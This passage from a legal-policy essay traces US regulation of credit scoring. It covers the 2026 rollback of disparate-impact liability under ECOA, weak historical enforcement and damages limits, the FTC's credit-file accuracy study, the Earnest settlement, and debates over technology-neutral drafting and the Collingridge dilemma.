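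The lender in the opening example is probably not liable under this reading, because it didn't choose its items for their effect on group B. That would probably be true even if its analysts had shown it the rebuilt card and it had kept the old one. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a rule will hurt a group is different from adopting it for that reason. A machine-learning model that learns stand-ins for race raises the same problem, since nobody intended them.

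The Bureau's argument compares ECOA with three laws, on employment, age discrimination in employment, and housing. The Supreme Court has allowed effects claims under all three, though none expressly mentions them. Each contains a phrase about results. The employment laws cover practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids a creditor "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed grounds. In the housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court made language about results central to the test for whether a statute allows effects claims.

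The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in June, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). In its view, nobody can discriminate "on the basis of" a trait without taking that trait into account. The office disclosed that in 2018, during Trump's first term, it had told the CFPB that the opposite reading was reasonable. It explained that the question in 2018 was whether that reading was permissible, while the question now was whether it was the best one.

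Consumer groups first argued from the statute's text. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objected that the Bureau had compared ECOA with other laws without examining ECOA's own words, "on the basis of". NCLC points out that the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs* when it explained why effects mattered. This helps their argument a little, but the employment statute in that case uses "because of", and ECOA still lacks the phrase about results.

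Their second answer relies on the law's history. NCLC stresses fifty years of consistent interpretation under both parties, during which Congress amended ECOA several times and left the effects test in place. The Court gave weight to a similar record in the housing case, but there every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted effects claims before Congress amended the law. Under ECOA, district courts had accepted them, while the appeals courts had mentioned or assumed the theory without ruling on it directly. The FTC adds that no court has yet applied the 2015 test to ECOA.

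The agencies' argument about the committee reports is weaker. The FTC argues that a Senate report from 1976 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1974, when it first wrote the ban. But the CFPB itself notes that Congress reenacted ECOA "in its entirety" in 1976, and the Senate committee was describing the bill that added race to the statute. The agencies have a simpler and better argument, that a committee report is not a law. The current Supreme Court tends to agree, so the agencies' textual argument will probably do well there. The question is much closer than either side's documents suggest.

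The FTC followed in August, announcing by a vote of 2 to 0 that it would bring no more effects claims under any statute. It also loosened the terms of earlier settlements with two car dealers and a former associate of a third (FTC). Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported the decision as bringing the agency into line with the rest of the administration.

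The FTC's main policy argument is that fear of liability pushes businesses to manage their results by race. Almost every practice affects some group more than another, so in its view no lender can be sure it is safe from liability. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that firms spend millions of dollars a year testing neutral practices. Both points have some force, but the effects test never made a gap between groups unlawful by itself. A lender with a sound scorecard and no equally good alternative had a complete defense.

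The FTC also gave up its newer theory that discrimination can be an "unfair" practice under Section 5. The theory would have applied to every industry the agency oversees. The FTC had charged several businesses under it since 2022, but no court ever ruled on it. The agency now notes that Section 5 names no protected groups and sets no rules for justifying a gap between groups, and argues that Congress is unlikely to have passed the broadest discrimination law in American history in 1938 without anyone noticing until 2022.

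### Who decides what ECOA means?

Until 2024, agencies often decided what unclear statutes meant. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept the responsible agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they preferred another. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still draw on the agency's reasoning.

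*Loper Bright* removed the main legal support for the Board's old footnote, and the CFPB's new text lacks that support too. An applicant can still bring an effects claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the Bureau's interpretation. The judge owes no more deference to the 2026 reading than to the 1977 one. If *Higgins*, the case of the rejected J.C. Penney customer, were heard today, the court could not rule for the store merely because the Board's regulations favored it.

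ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stops looking at the effects of its scorecard in 2026 can therefore argue that it relied on the Bureau's rule. Applicants who persuade a court that the rule misreads the statute may benefit only on future loans.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule itself. In late May, *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB* (WRE News, 2026) reported the first, filed in federal court in Washington. The Alliance objects to the rule's substance and to the Bureau's procedure, including what it considers a short comment period, a poor cost-benefit analysis, and a failure to consult small businesses. It also disputes the authority of the Bureau's acting director. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts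 association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced it on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund.

If the Alliance wins on procedure alone, the old text returns, but it is only a sentence about legislative history that no court has to follow. The plaintiffs would gain the most from a ruling that ECOA itself covers effects, but a ruling that it does not would be their worst outcome, because a future CFPB could not easily undo it with another rule.

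A later Bureau could still try to justify an effects rule as a safeguard against hidden discrimination, using the power Congress gave the Board, and later the CFPB, to make rules that prevent lenders from evading the Act. In July 2024, two weeks after *Loper Bright*, a federal appeals court in Chicago relied partly on that power when it upheld a different part of Regulation B, the ban on discouraging people from applying. The Board did not make this argument for an effects rule in 1977, when it relied only on the committee reports.

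### What is left

Borrowers can challenge the effects of a mortgage scorecard under the Fair Housing Act, without relying on ECOA, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still stands. The Act also covers home equity loans and loans for repairs. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on effects claims, but it cannot repeal the Court's decision. The Act does not cover age, however, so an older borrower who loses points because of how a model treats account age would have no claim under it.

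For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law is now the surest basis for a claim. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that practices with discriminatory effects may break state law, and Maryland added protection against such effects to its housing law in May 2026. The FTC's statement expressly leaves state law unchanged, and state judges have little reason to follow the CFPB's view of a federal act when they interpret state statutes. A national lender that uses one scorecard everywhere therefore still has reason to test it for discriminatory effects, at least if it lends in those states. State officials have already brought cases of this kind.

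## Who enforced these rules, and what went unpunished?

State officials were late to start enforcing these rules. For most of the fifty years since Congress passed ECOA, enforcement fell to bank examiners, federal agencies that could sue, and applicants who went to court. They could act only on what they saw. Examiners saw a bank's forms, policies and loan files. The FTC, which covered retailers, finance companies and most other lenders outside banking, relied heavily on consumers to report violations. Applicants saw a form and a letter. Hardly anyone saw a scorecard together with a record of the applicants it rejected.

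### Three hours per bank

In 1977 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC began examining banks' compliance with consumer law separately from their finances. Examiners found violations at most banks. In its *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1979), the Federal Reserve Board reported that about 78 percent of its state-chartered banks broke Regulation B. The OCC's figure for national banks was 89 percent, down from 97 percent in the previous period.

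The great majority of the Board's findings concerned noncompliant application forms. The OCC considered its own findings more serious and reported patterns of substantive violations at 66 percent of its banks. Most of these involved banks requesting and considering information they should not have. Others involved demands for a spouse's signature, an obstacle for married women who wanted credit of their own. But the Board's staff had already noticed that examiners often found procedural violations and were much less successful at finding discrimination itself. The Board hired a consultant to study the problem.

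The FDIC had the same trouble. Sprague (1979), the agency's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement on Fair Mortgage Lending Laws and Regulations* that 62 percent of recent examination reports cited a fair housing problem. Most of the problems were technical, such as a bank's failure to put up the required poster. Sprague conceded that the FDIC was still working out "how best to uncover substantive discriminatory practices".

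One reason may be that the agency's examiners had little time for ECOA. According to the agency's timesheets, they conducted about 4,500 compliance examinations in the first nine months of 1979 and spent 14,596 hours on ECOA, or a little over three hours per bank. They had to check fifteen laws and an executive order, and they spent 44 percent of their time on the Truth in Lending Act, the 1968 law on disclosing the cost of credit. In three hours an examiner can read an application form and sample some refusals, but can't rebuild a scorecard from old accounts. Examiners also needed a regional director's approval to interview customers.

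Regulators usually responded to violations with persuasion. The FDIC issued 17 cease-and-desist orders for fair-lending violations in three years, while its examiners cited ECOA violations in 2,250 reports in the first nine months of 1979 alone. The FTC received complaints or questions about ECOA from more than 11,000 consumers in fiscal 1978. It accepted one consent order and obtained one consent judgment.

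By 2010 the Federal Reserve had a fuller method for examining scoring systems. Braunstein (2010), head of the Board's consumer division, testified in *Credit scoring* that examiners reviewed every factor in a system that a lender had built for itself. They looked first for forbidden factors, then for factors that might stand in for race or sex or have an unlawful effect. If a factor concerned them, they could check how well it predicted repayment and whether another might replace it. A lender that had bought its system had to get answers to the examiners' questions from the developer, so examiners could question a firm like Fair Isaac through its customers, even though ECOA does not cover such firms.

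Braunstein also said that examiners used Regulation B's four conditions for a sound system as a benchmark even when a lender did not score age, as most did not. This made the optional standard less optional in bank examinations than it appears in the regulation. But Braunstein added that meeting the conditions gave more confidence that a system had no disparate impact. That does not follow, because the old card in the earlier example predicted as well as the rebuilt one and still turned away 60 more people from group B.

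### What the cases attacked

Rohner (1979), a law professor at Catholic University, counted only "a handful of reported cases" since 1975 in the survey *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, and no claim under the effects test had succeeded. Kathleen Carroll beat Exxon over its uninformative letter, but the court found that she had not made even a preliminary case that its scoring system worked against single people by using the number of dependents. In another suit, the plaintiff claimed that a card issuer's preference for long job tenure hurt women, but dropped the claim when an analysis of the issuer's applications showed no statistically significant bias. The applicant also lost in *Cherry*, the later Amoco case about ZIP codes.

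Applicants and agencies did much better in cases about refusal letters. Alden's, a Chicago mail-order house, settled with the FTC in 1978. It had automatically refused waitresses but not waiters, and it agreed to stop. It also agreed to name the four items on which an applicant's points fell furthest below the maximum. On the invented card, that formula would list every item on which the applicant with 74 points lost points. Federated Department Stores accepted the same formula that November, paid a $50,000 penalty and had to contact people it had refused. A court ruled against Diners Club for telling an applicant, O'Quinn, only that he had too few points.

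Later federal cases often targeted decisions people made alongside the score. In 1999 the Justice Department accused Deposit Guaranty National Bank of letting staff override scores in ways that hurt Black applicants, and Associates National Bank of requiring higher scores from people who applied in Spanish. In 2013 Ally agreed to pay $98 million over claims that car dealers charged minority borrowers higher markups on its loans.

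| What the case attacked | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An item the lender scored or considered | Carroll (dependents), job tenure, Cherry (ZIP codes) | No applicant won |
| The reasons in the letter | Alden's, Federated, Montgomery Ward, J.C. Penney, Carroll, O'Quinn, Fischl, Higgins | Lenders settled or lost, except against Higgins |
| Overrides or separate cutoffs | Deposit Guaranty, Associates | Lenders settled |
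| Discretion over price | Ally | Lender settled |

No court appears to have ruled that the items or weights of a credit scorecard were unlawful because of their effects. This survey is incomplete, though. Rohner listed effects claims against Montgomery Ward and J.C. Penney that no court had yet resolved, and private settlements leave little trace.

The difference probably has more to do with how hard each violation is to prove than with how often lenders broke each rule. An agency can show that a letter is wrong with the letter, the scorecard and one applicant's answers. Showing that a scorecard item is unlawful requires knowing the race or sex of everyone who applied, which Cherry could not find out.

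### Why few applicants sued

Scoring also removed the simplest way to prove discrimination. A Black applicant refused by a loan officer could look for a white applicant with the same income and payment record who got the loan. A scorecard gives those two applicants the same points, so comparing them can't reveal discrimination. An applicant who suspects bias can demand the scorecard in discovery, but must file a lawsuit before seeing the main evidence.

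Suing under ECOA also offered applicants little money. Rohner contrasted ECOA with the Truth in Lending Act, which had produced a flood of suits and guaranteed a winning borrower at least $100. ECOA sets no minimum. An applicant can recover proven losses and legal costs, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A class of applicants can recover no more than $500,000 in punitive damages, or 1 percent of the lender's net worth if that is less. Congress has not raised these limits since 1976. If a large lender used an unlawful scorecard to refuse 100,000 people, a class action could win them at most $5 each in punitive damages. O'Quinn won against Diners Club and received legal costs but no damages.

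The FCRA looks more generous. A consumer can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving any loss, and the Act does not cap the total for a class. The same 100,000 people could in theory collect between $10 million and $100 million, though two Supreme Court decisions have made such awards harder to get.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the insurer had set prices for new customers partly from their credit reports. It did not notify those who paid more as a result, because it thought a first price could not be an "increase". The Court held that it could. The Court also helped consumers by holding that "willful" violations include reckless ones. But it found that Safeco's misreading had not been reckless, since the text was unclear, no federal appeals court had ruled on the question, and the FTC had given no authoritative guidance. A company that reasonably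 misreads the Act therefore owes at most the losses each person can prove, and few people can prove any from a missing notice.

This defense is most useful when a practice is new, because courts and agencies have not yet said how the law applies to it. Early adopters can choose the least burdensome reading of the law, and if a court later rejects that reading, they can answer that nobody had told them otherwise. Eightfold, the hiring software company, can make that argument if the court decides its scores are consumer reports.

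*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned people whom the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The company had compared only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer saw the alert and refused to sell it to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could sue over the false alerts. The majority reasoned that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside the company had seen the error.

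An error can thus stay in a credit file for years without the person being able to sue over it in federal court. State courts do not have to follow this limit, as the dissent pointed out, and a federal agency that knows of an error can still act before any harm occurs.

### How many files were wrong?

For decades after the FCRA took effect, nobody had a reliable national measure of how accurate credit files were. In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to study the question. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) presented the main results of the first national study to involve consumers, the firms that supply data, the bureaus and Fair Isaac.

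The FTC's contractors recruited 1,001 people and reviewed 2,968 credit reports from the three national bureaus with them. When participants found something wrong that could affect their credit score, the contractors encouraged them to dispute it through the ordinary legal process. Fair Isaac calculated what the score would be if every complaint were correct. After the bureaus responded, the contractors pulled new reports and compared the scores.

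| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed an error that might affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

According to the FTC, over half of the 129 people saw no score change by as much as 20 points, and about one participant in 250 saw a change of more than 100. But the bureaus held files on about 200 million people, so if the sample was representative, some 10 million had errors large enough to raise the price of a car loan.

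Slides on the Utah Legislature's website presented the same data more favorably, reporting that 97.8 percent of credit reports were "materially accurate." That figure counts reports instead of people, since 65 of the 2,968 reports moved someone to a better tier. Both counts are correct, but the count of people is a better measure of the harm, because lenders often look at all three reports and one bad report can be enough to hurt a borrower.

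The study's weaknesses could have made its count of errors too low or too high. Only 3.9 percent of the people invited took part, though the FTC compared them with those who did not and expected any bias to be modest. The study counted an error as confirmed only if the bureau changed the report, so it missed mistakes that a lender insisted were correct. But a bureau must delete a debt that the lender fails to verify, so some of the confirmed errors were probably accurate entries. Participants mostly disputed items that hurt them, and the study could not measure errors that helped them. Of the 206 people who got a change, 109 said a report still contained an error.

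### Inside the models

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) gives the most direct account yet of examiners testing scoring models. The examiners reviewed credit card lenders whose models, some built with machine learning, produced lower approval rates and higher prices for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They then looked for alternative models, similar to the rebuilt card in the earlier example. They kept each lender's credit strategy, learning algorithm and settings, and used free software designed to reduce gaps between groups. For most of the models, they found alternatives that appeared to narrow the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

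The Federal Reserve's studies of credit scores had left open whether such alternatives existed.

Some car lenders used models with more than a thousand inputs, many of them unusual in credit scoring, and had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before using them. They kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much, even when their own analysis had marked it as highly predictive of a protected trait. They also had not checked whether their method of choosing reasons for refusal letters produced accurate ones, although the Board had required forty years earlier that reasons match the factors a lender actually scored.

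The findings are limited as evidence because the CFPB did not disclose the lenders' names or number, the size of the gaps, or how much less accurate the alternatives were. "Appeared" is also the CFPB's own word. The CFPB reported no penalties. It told the card lenders to search for less discriminatory models and document their choices, which they had begun to do. It told the car lenders to validate their reasons, and it was still reviewing their responses.

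### The retreat

The CFPB released these findings on the last Friday before the change of administration, as lawyers recalled in Troutman's *The FinReg Frontier*. In an April memo to staff, *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities* (Paoletta, 2025), the Bureau's chief legal officer ordered a 50 percent cut in examinations and similar reviews. The Bureau would bring no bias cases based only on statistics and would pursue intentional discrimination with "actual identified victims". It would also leave more work to the states and give low priority to student loans and consumer data.

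Paoletta argued that examinations had multiplied and raised costs for businesses and their customers, and that the Bureau should concentrate on returning money to people with measurable losses. That is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget on fraud, but it suits credit scoring badly, because people refused by a flawed model rarely know it. A lender could find them by running its old applications through a better model and listing everyone whose result changed, but it would need a reason to do so.

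That May, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its circulars. The SBA Office of Advocacy noted in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the Bureau was still reviewing the documents. NCLC advised consumer lawyers that they could keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court, where a judge may still find them persuasive. But a company accused of willfully breaking the FCRA can now point to the withdrawal as a sign that its reading of the law was reasonable, and that argument is valuable under *Safeco*.

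The CFPB also dismissed 17 of the 34 enforcement actions under way at the end of January 2025, all but one of them permanently, according to Mondaq's *GAO Issues Initial Report Addressing CFPB Reorganization and Downsizing Efforts*, a summary of a review by Congress's audit office. The CFPB planned to lay off 88 percent of its staff, including 90 percent of those in supervision. Courts paused the layoffs, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported, and the CFPB disputed the audit's accuracy. In its own *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025), however, the CFPB reported closing 76 percent of its supervisory actions, nearly 1,500 of them. Because the lenders in the January findings are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether the orders to search for better models were among the actions it closed.

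In January 2026, CFPB officials told examiners to expect fewer than 70 examinations that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *CFPB reportedly set to resume virtual examinations* (2026) compares that with an average of more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, though that category may include more than full examinations.

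### Massachusetts and Earnest

The states have done a little of this work. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it denied, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The allegations cover almost every kind of violation in the table above and, unusually, an item on the scorecard itself.

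That item was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which people from a given college default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement text, alleges that Earnest used this rate to score applicants for student loan refinancing, and that doing so penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Using the rate meant judging applicants partly by how their classmates had repaid, just as Amoco's use of ZIP codes meant judging them partly by how their neighbors had.

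The office separately alleged that until 2018 underwriters could override the model's recommendations, and that they discussed their own biases in internal messages. An applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a discount that the score did not support. Earnest then allegedly designed a later model partly to reproduce those decisions. The Senate committee had said in 1976 that this kind of scorecard would not count as sound.

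Staff picked the reasons for the letters from a drop-down menu that at times lacked school-related items, although the model scored them. If the real reason was missing, they chose another, a practice the Board had forbidden in 1983. When Earnest used a model to generate reasons automatically, it sometimes produced none, and an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant without being able to see inside it.

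Massachusetts could read internal messages because its attorney general can demand documents from a company under investigation. An applicant could not have learned any of this from a refusal letter. But the process was slow, and the settlement came nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the default rate in September 2017. The agreement requires annual fair lending tests, an inventory of models and records of each decision, so its main value may be its effect on Earnest's future conduct.

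The office also brought its claim about the default rate both as a violation of ECOA and as an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The federal agencies' rejection of the effects test in 2026 weakens the first claim much more than the second. But this was one settlement with one lender, and most states have nothing like a corps of examiners for nonbank lenders.

### Unseen compliance

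Defenders of the system can fairly object that counting lawsuits measures it poorly. No lawsuit results when an examiner persuades a bank to change a form, or when a model builder drops a doubtful item before anyone sees it. There is evidence of both. When the Federal Reserve examined banks for a second time in 1978, 28 percent had repeated a violation from the first visit, so most had fixed what examiners found. Fair Isaac left age and other sensitive items out of its main score. The card lenders in the 2025 findings began changing how they chose models without a lawsuit, far sooner than the Earnest case ended.

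The same record also suggests the limits of quiet compliance. In that second round of examinations, 73 percent of the banks still had some violation. Lenders seem to follow rules that a compliance officer can check by reading a form or a list, but they have done less well on duties that require testing results, such as giving accurate reasons or looking for a less harmful model. The credit bureaus had a commercial interest in accurate files and a legal duty to correct them, yet one in five participants in the FTC study still got something in their files changed.

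None of this shows how the average lender behaves. The CFPB chose which lenders to examine and may have picked the ones it was worried about. Most participants in the accuracy study found no error that mattered. But the argument from unseen compliance depends on examiners continuing to visit, since many of the benefits it relies on began with their findings. Banks' own regulators will still examine them, but the CFPB was the only federal agency that sent examiners to many finance companies and online lenders.

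## How long did the law take, and did neutral drafting help?

How long the law lagged behind credit scoring depends heavily on the starting date. When Earnest settled with Massachusetts in 2025, lenders had been required for 42 years to give reasons that matched what they scored. Lawyers often describe gaps like this as the law lagging behind technology, as if there were a single starting date.

| Question | Answer | Counting from the statute | Counting from a later event |
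|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lender's reasons name items it really scored? | Yes, April 1983 | 7 years (1976) | 5 years from the FTC's settlement with Alden's (1978) |
| Can people get their bureau score? | Yes, for a fee, December 2003 | 33 years (1970) | 14 years from the FICO score (1989) |
| Must a refusal letter show the score? | Yes, July 2011 | 41 years (1970) | 22 years from the FICO score (1989) |
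| How often must a lender revalidate its scorecard? | As often as professional standards require, 1996 | 20 years (1976) | Under a year from the Board's proposal (1996) |
| How common are errors in credit files? | One person in five got a correction, 2012 | 42 years (1970) | 9 years from Congress's order (2003) |
| Does ECOA cover unintended effects? | Still open | 50 years (1976) | 47 years from the first *Cherry* ruling (1979) |
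| Does a European credit bureau make the decision when it produces a score? | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on it, December 2023 | 28 years (1995) | 5 years from the GDPR (2018) |

Counting the delay from the statute's passage can be unfair to the people who wrote it, because lenders could not buy a general bureau score until 1987, more than halfway through the 33 years before disclosure. The delay was eight years if counted from 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac steered mortgage lenders to FICO scores. In 1996, seven years after the FICO score appeared, Congress chose to exclude scores from consumers' right to see their files, and it did not reverse that decision for another seven years.

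The European delay is also shorter if counted from when the question reached the EU Court of Justice. The EU's 1995 data protection directive limited decisions based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR kept the rule. But the Court of Justice usually rules on such points only when a national court asks, and it was 2021 before a German court first asked whether the rule covered credit scoring. The Court of Justice answered about two years later.

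An earlier starting date can also lengthen a lag. Finance companies had used commercial scorecards since 1958, so the first people they refused would have waited 25 years for the reasons rule. Whether a hiring vendor's scores are consumer reports, the question raised in *Kistler* in January 2026, has been open for 56 years if we count from the 1970 statute, but for less than one if we count from the lawsuit.

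### Where the time went

Each total includes the time it took for someone to notice a problem, for agencies and courts to interpret the statute, sometimes for Congress to amend it, and for officials to enforce the result.

Kathleen Carroll noticed a problem with Exxon's refusal letter as soon as she read it. Borrowers who unknowingly paid more than others had no such letter to alert them. Errors in credit files took longest to measure, because people could find errors in their own files but nobody had a reliable national count.

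Interpreting the law on refusal letters took four years, from the Board's staff paper in 1979 to the rule in 1983. Interpreting the effects test has taken fifty years so far, and no federal appeals court has ruled directly on whether ECOA allows claims based on it. Applicants lost on the facts, as Cherry did, or settled, and settlements don't clarify the statute.

Even after Congress amends a statute, the change may take years to reach borrowers. The pricing notice that Congress created in 2003 reached them seven years later. In July 2010 Congress required lenders to print the credit score on that notice, and lenders had to comply exactly one year later. That duty was much simpler, because lenders already had the score and didn't have to compare one borrower with another.

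The seven years in the table cover only the time it took to write the rule. Enforcement has no natural end date, and nobody knows how long most lenders took to obey the rule. As late as January 2025, the CFPB was reporting car lenders that had not checked the reasons they gave for credit decisions.

### What made the wait shorter or longer

Regulators settled the reasons question sooner than the score question partly because they did not need Congress. The Board could write rules under ECOA, while the FTC could at first publish only commentary under the FCRA. When the FTC changed its position on score disclosure in the early 1990s, it therefore had no binding rule to repeal.

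Rulemaking power did not guarantee speed, though, since the same Board left the revalidation of scorecards to the industry for twenty years. Refused applicants received letters and complained about them, and the Montgomery Ward case exposed a fault in the Board's own form. But applicants receive no notice when a lender's scorecard is out of date.

Organized lenders could get the law changed quickly. They asked Congress in 1975 to protect their scoring systems and got the age exception within about a year. In 2003 they unintentionally sped up score disclosure because they needed a deal before the temporary bar on state laws expired.

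California's example mattered too. The state passed its score law in September 2000, and Congress adopted much the same right 39 months later. No state could go first on requiring scores in refusal letters, and that requirement took until 2011. Seven questions are too few to separate these causes, especially since the calls to the FTC, California's law and the approaching deadline all came within five years of one another.

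### The argument over neutral wording

Defenders of technology-neutral statutes think such wording saves lawmakers from having to update the law for each invention. AEI, a Washington think tank, made this argument in a commentary on Colorado's AI law: "Technologies and marketing terms change rapidly. Human interests don't." In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further, proposing to leave most new technology to old general law, above all tort, contract and fraud, which judges develop case by case. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot know enough about a changing technology to write good rules for it, and that the largest firms end up shaping the rules. Agencies, meanwhile, face so many procedural steps that they avoid updating their rules and issue informal guidance instead.

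The credit record supports much of this. ECOA's ban on discrimination and its duty to give reasons applied to punch cards, bureau scores and machine learning without amendment. The pricing notice shows how slow rulemaking can be. The CFPB's circulars on AI and credit closely fit Dickinson's account of guidance, because the Bureau issued them without a rulemaking and withdrew them within three years, while the interpretations the Board adopted after public comment in 1983 are still in force.

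In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) is more doubtful about how much wording can achieve. Many inventions cause no legal trouble, but problems arise when a technology makes new conduct possible. Lawmakers may want a special rule, as Congress did for the use of age in credit scoring. It may be unclear how an old rule applies, as with giving reasons for a decision made by a point system. A rule may also cover too much or too little, or remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed.

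Neutral wording can't prevent all of this, because a rule general enough to survive any invention would be too general to use. Bennett Moses imagines a car safety law rewritten as a duty to preserve human life, which would give manufacturers no guidance on brakes. The advice is to draft as generally as is workable and to be wary of words that only happen to fit the present.

The FCRA's definition of a file, for example, covers information a bureau has "retained". In 1970 that was nearly everything a bureau could tell a lender, but that changed once bureaus calculated scores on demand. A drafter could have avoided the gap without foreseeing scores, by covering whatever a bureau tells lenders about a person.

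Critics of neutrality have mostly studied surveillance and copyright. Some argue that a neutral surveillance law ends up covering tools that no legislator examined, whereas a law about one tool becomes obsolete when people stop using it, so the legislature has to look again. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) sets out four objections that Brad Greenberg, a copyright scholar, raised that year. First, legislators cannot predict the drawbacks of applying an old rule to a new tool. Second, broad wording creates uncertainty, and legislators who believe their statute is future-proof are slow to resolve it. Third, results depend on whether a judge looks at how a device works or at what it does. Fourth, supposedly neutral rules favor the established businesses that lawmakers wrote them around.

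Greenberg's point about judges fits credit scoring well. In *Zabriskie* the Ninth Circuit looked at how the software worked and concluded that the lenders did the evaluating, while in *SCHUFA* the European court looked at the score's effect on applicants and held the bureau responsible. The courts applied different statutes, so the comparison is loose, but both results depended largely on the viewpoint the court chose. The objection about favoritism also fits, though here the favoritism was toward the judgment of loan officers. ECOA's duty to give reasons was neutral, but the Board's first checklist suited human judgment and had no box for some of the things that lenders scored.

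Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's diagnosis but replies that specific categories only create more boundaries to dispute. The 2003 definition of a credit score supports this. It covers only scores based on credit history, so lenders had to ask whether a mortgage score that also used the value of the house counted.

Specific provisions in credit law also did not expire in the useful way that the surveillance critics describe. The age exception is the most technology-specific part of ECOA, and it is still in Regulation B. Lenders that don't score age ignore its conditions, so Congress has had little reason to return to it. Congress did return to the bar on state laws, because that provision was set to expire. The part of ECOA that aged worst is its limit on an applicant's punitive damages, which has nothing to do with technology and has lost more than four-fifths of its value to inflation.

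Neutral wording probably saved Congress from rewriting the duty to give reasons each time a new kind of model appeared, but it did little to shorten the argument over what the duty required. Bennett Moses expected agencies, law reform bodies, and judges who read statutes for their purpose to settle such arguments, and counted on *Chevron* deference, which ended in 2024, to let agencies resolve doubts quickly.

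### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, offered an explanation for late regulation that has little to do with drafting. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that society can still steer a young technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates the argument's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they still hold.

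The assumption about knowledge is only partly true for credit scoring. When the Senate debated scoring in 1976, commercial scorecards were eighteen years old, and dissenters already objected that lenders should not judge applicants by the record of similar people. But the senators lacked good evidence about how scorecards affected different groups, and another thirty years of experience did not supply it. That evidence came only when the Federal Reserve matched credit files to Social Security records.

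The evidence fits the assumption about power better. Between 1974 and 1976, before any lender could buy a general bureau score, Congress barred scorecards from using sex, race and several other items. In 1979, when card issuers were already using ZIP codes, it considered but did not pass a ban on judging applicants by where they lived. The later American rules in the table mostly gave people information, such as the reasons for a decision or their score. They left lenders free to use the same items with the same weights, which made the rules much easier for the industry to accept.

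Scorecards are easy to change, and lenders have to rebuild them as their applicants change. Collingridge's remedies, according to Genus and Stirling, included keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. Thousands of separate custom scorecards come close to this, since one lender can replace a bad card without asking anyone. A bureau score that most lenders share does not, and neither does a mortgage market whose two largest buyers recommend that score.

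*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but rarely prevents control. Regulation often came late and then caught up, as it did with car exhaust. It caught up most easily when regulators already understood how a new technology did harm. Credit scoring looks like such a case, because unfair refusals and false records were familiar long before computers. But a lender or regulator without data on race cannot see how a scorecard affects Black applicants, whereas an inspector can measure the exhaust of any car.

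The article also warns that the law's catching up counts as success only if the harm done in the meantime can be reversed. A borrower who overpaid on a car loan in 1998 got no refund when the pricing notice requirement took effect in 2011.

### Hoofnagle on regulating the use of data

Hoofnagle (2013) judged the same history more harshly, concluding in *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data* that the Act gave people more transparency and fairer procedures but did not make the credit bureaus accountable to them. Some policy advocates were then proposing that governments stop limiting what data firms collect and regulate only what they do with it. The Act had already worked partly in this way for four decades. It lists the permitted uses of a credit report, including lending, insurance and hiring, and forbids the rest.

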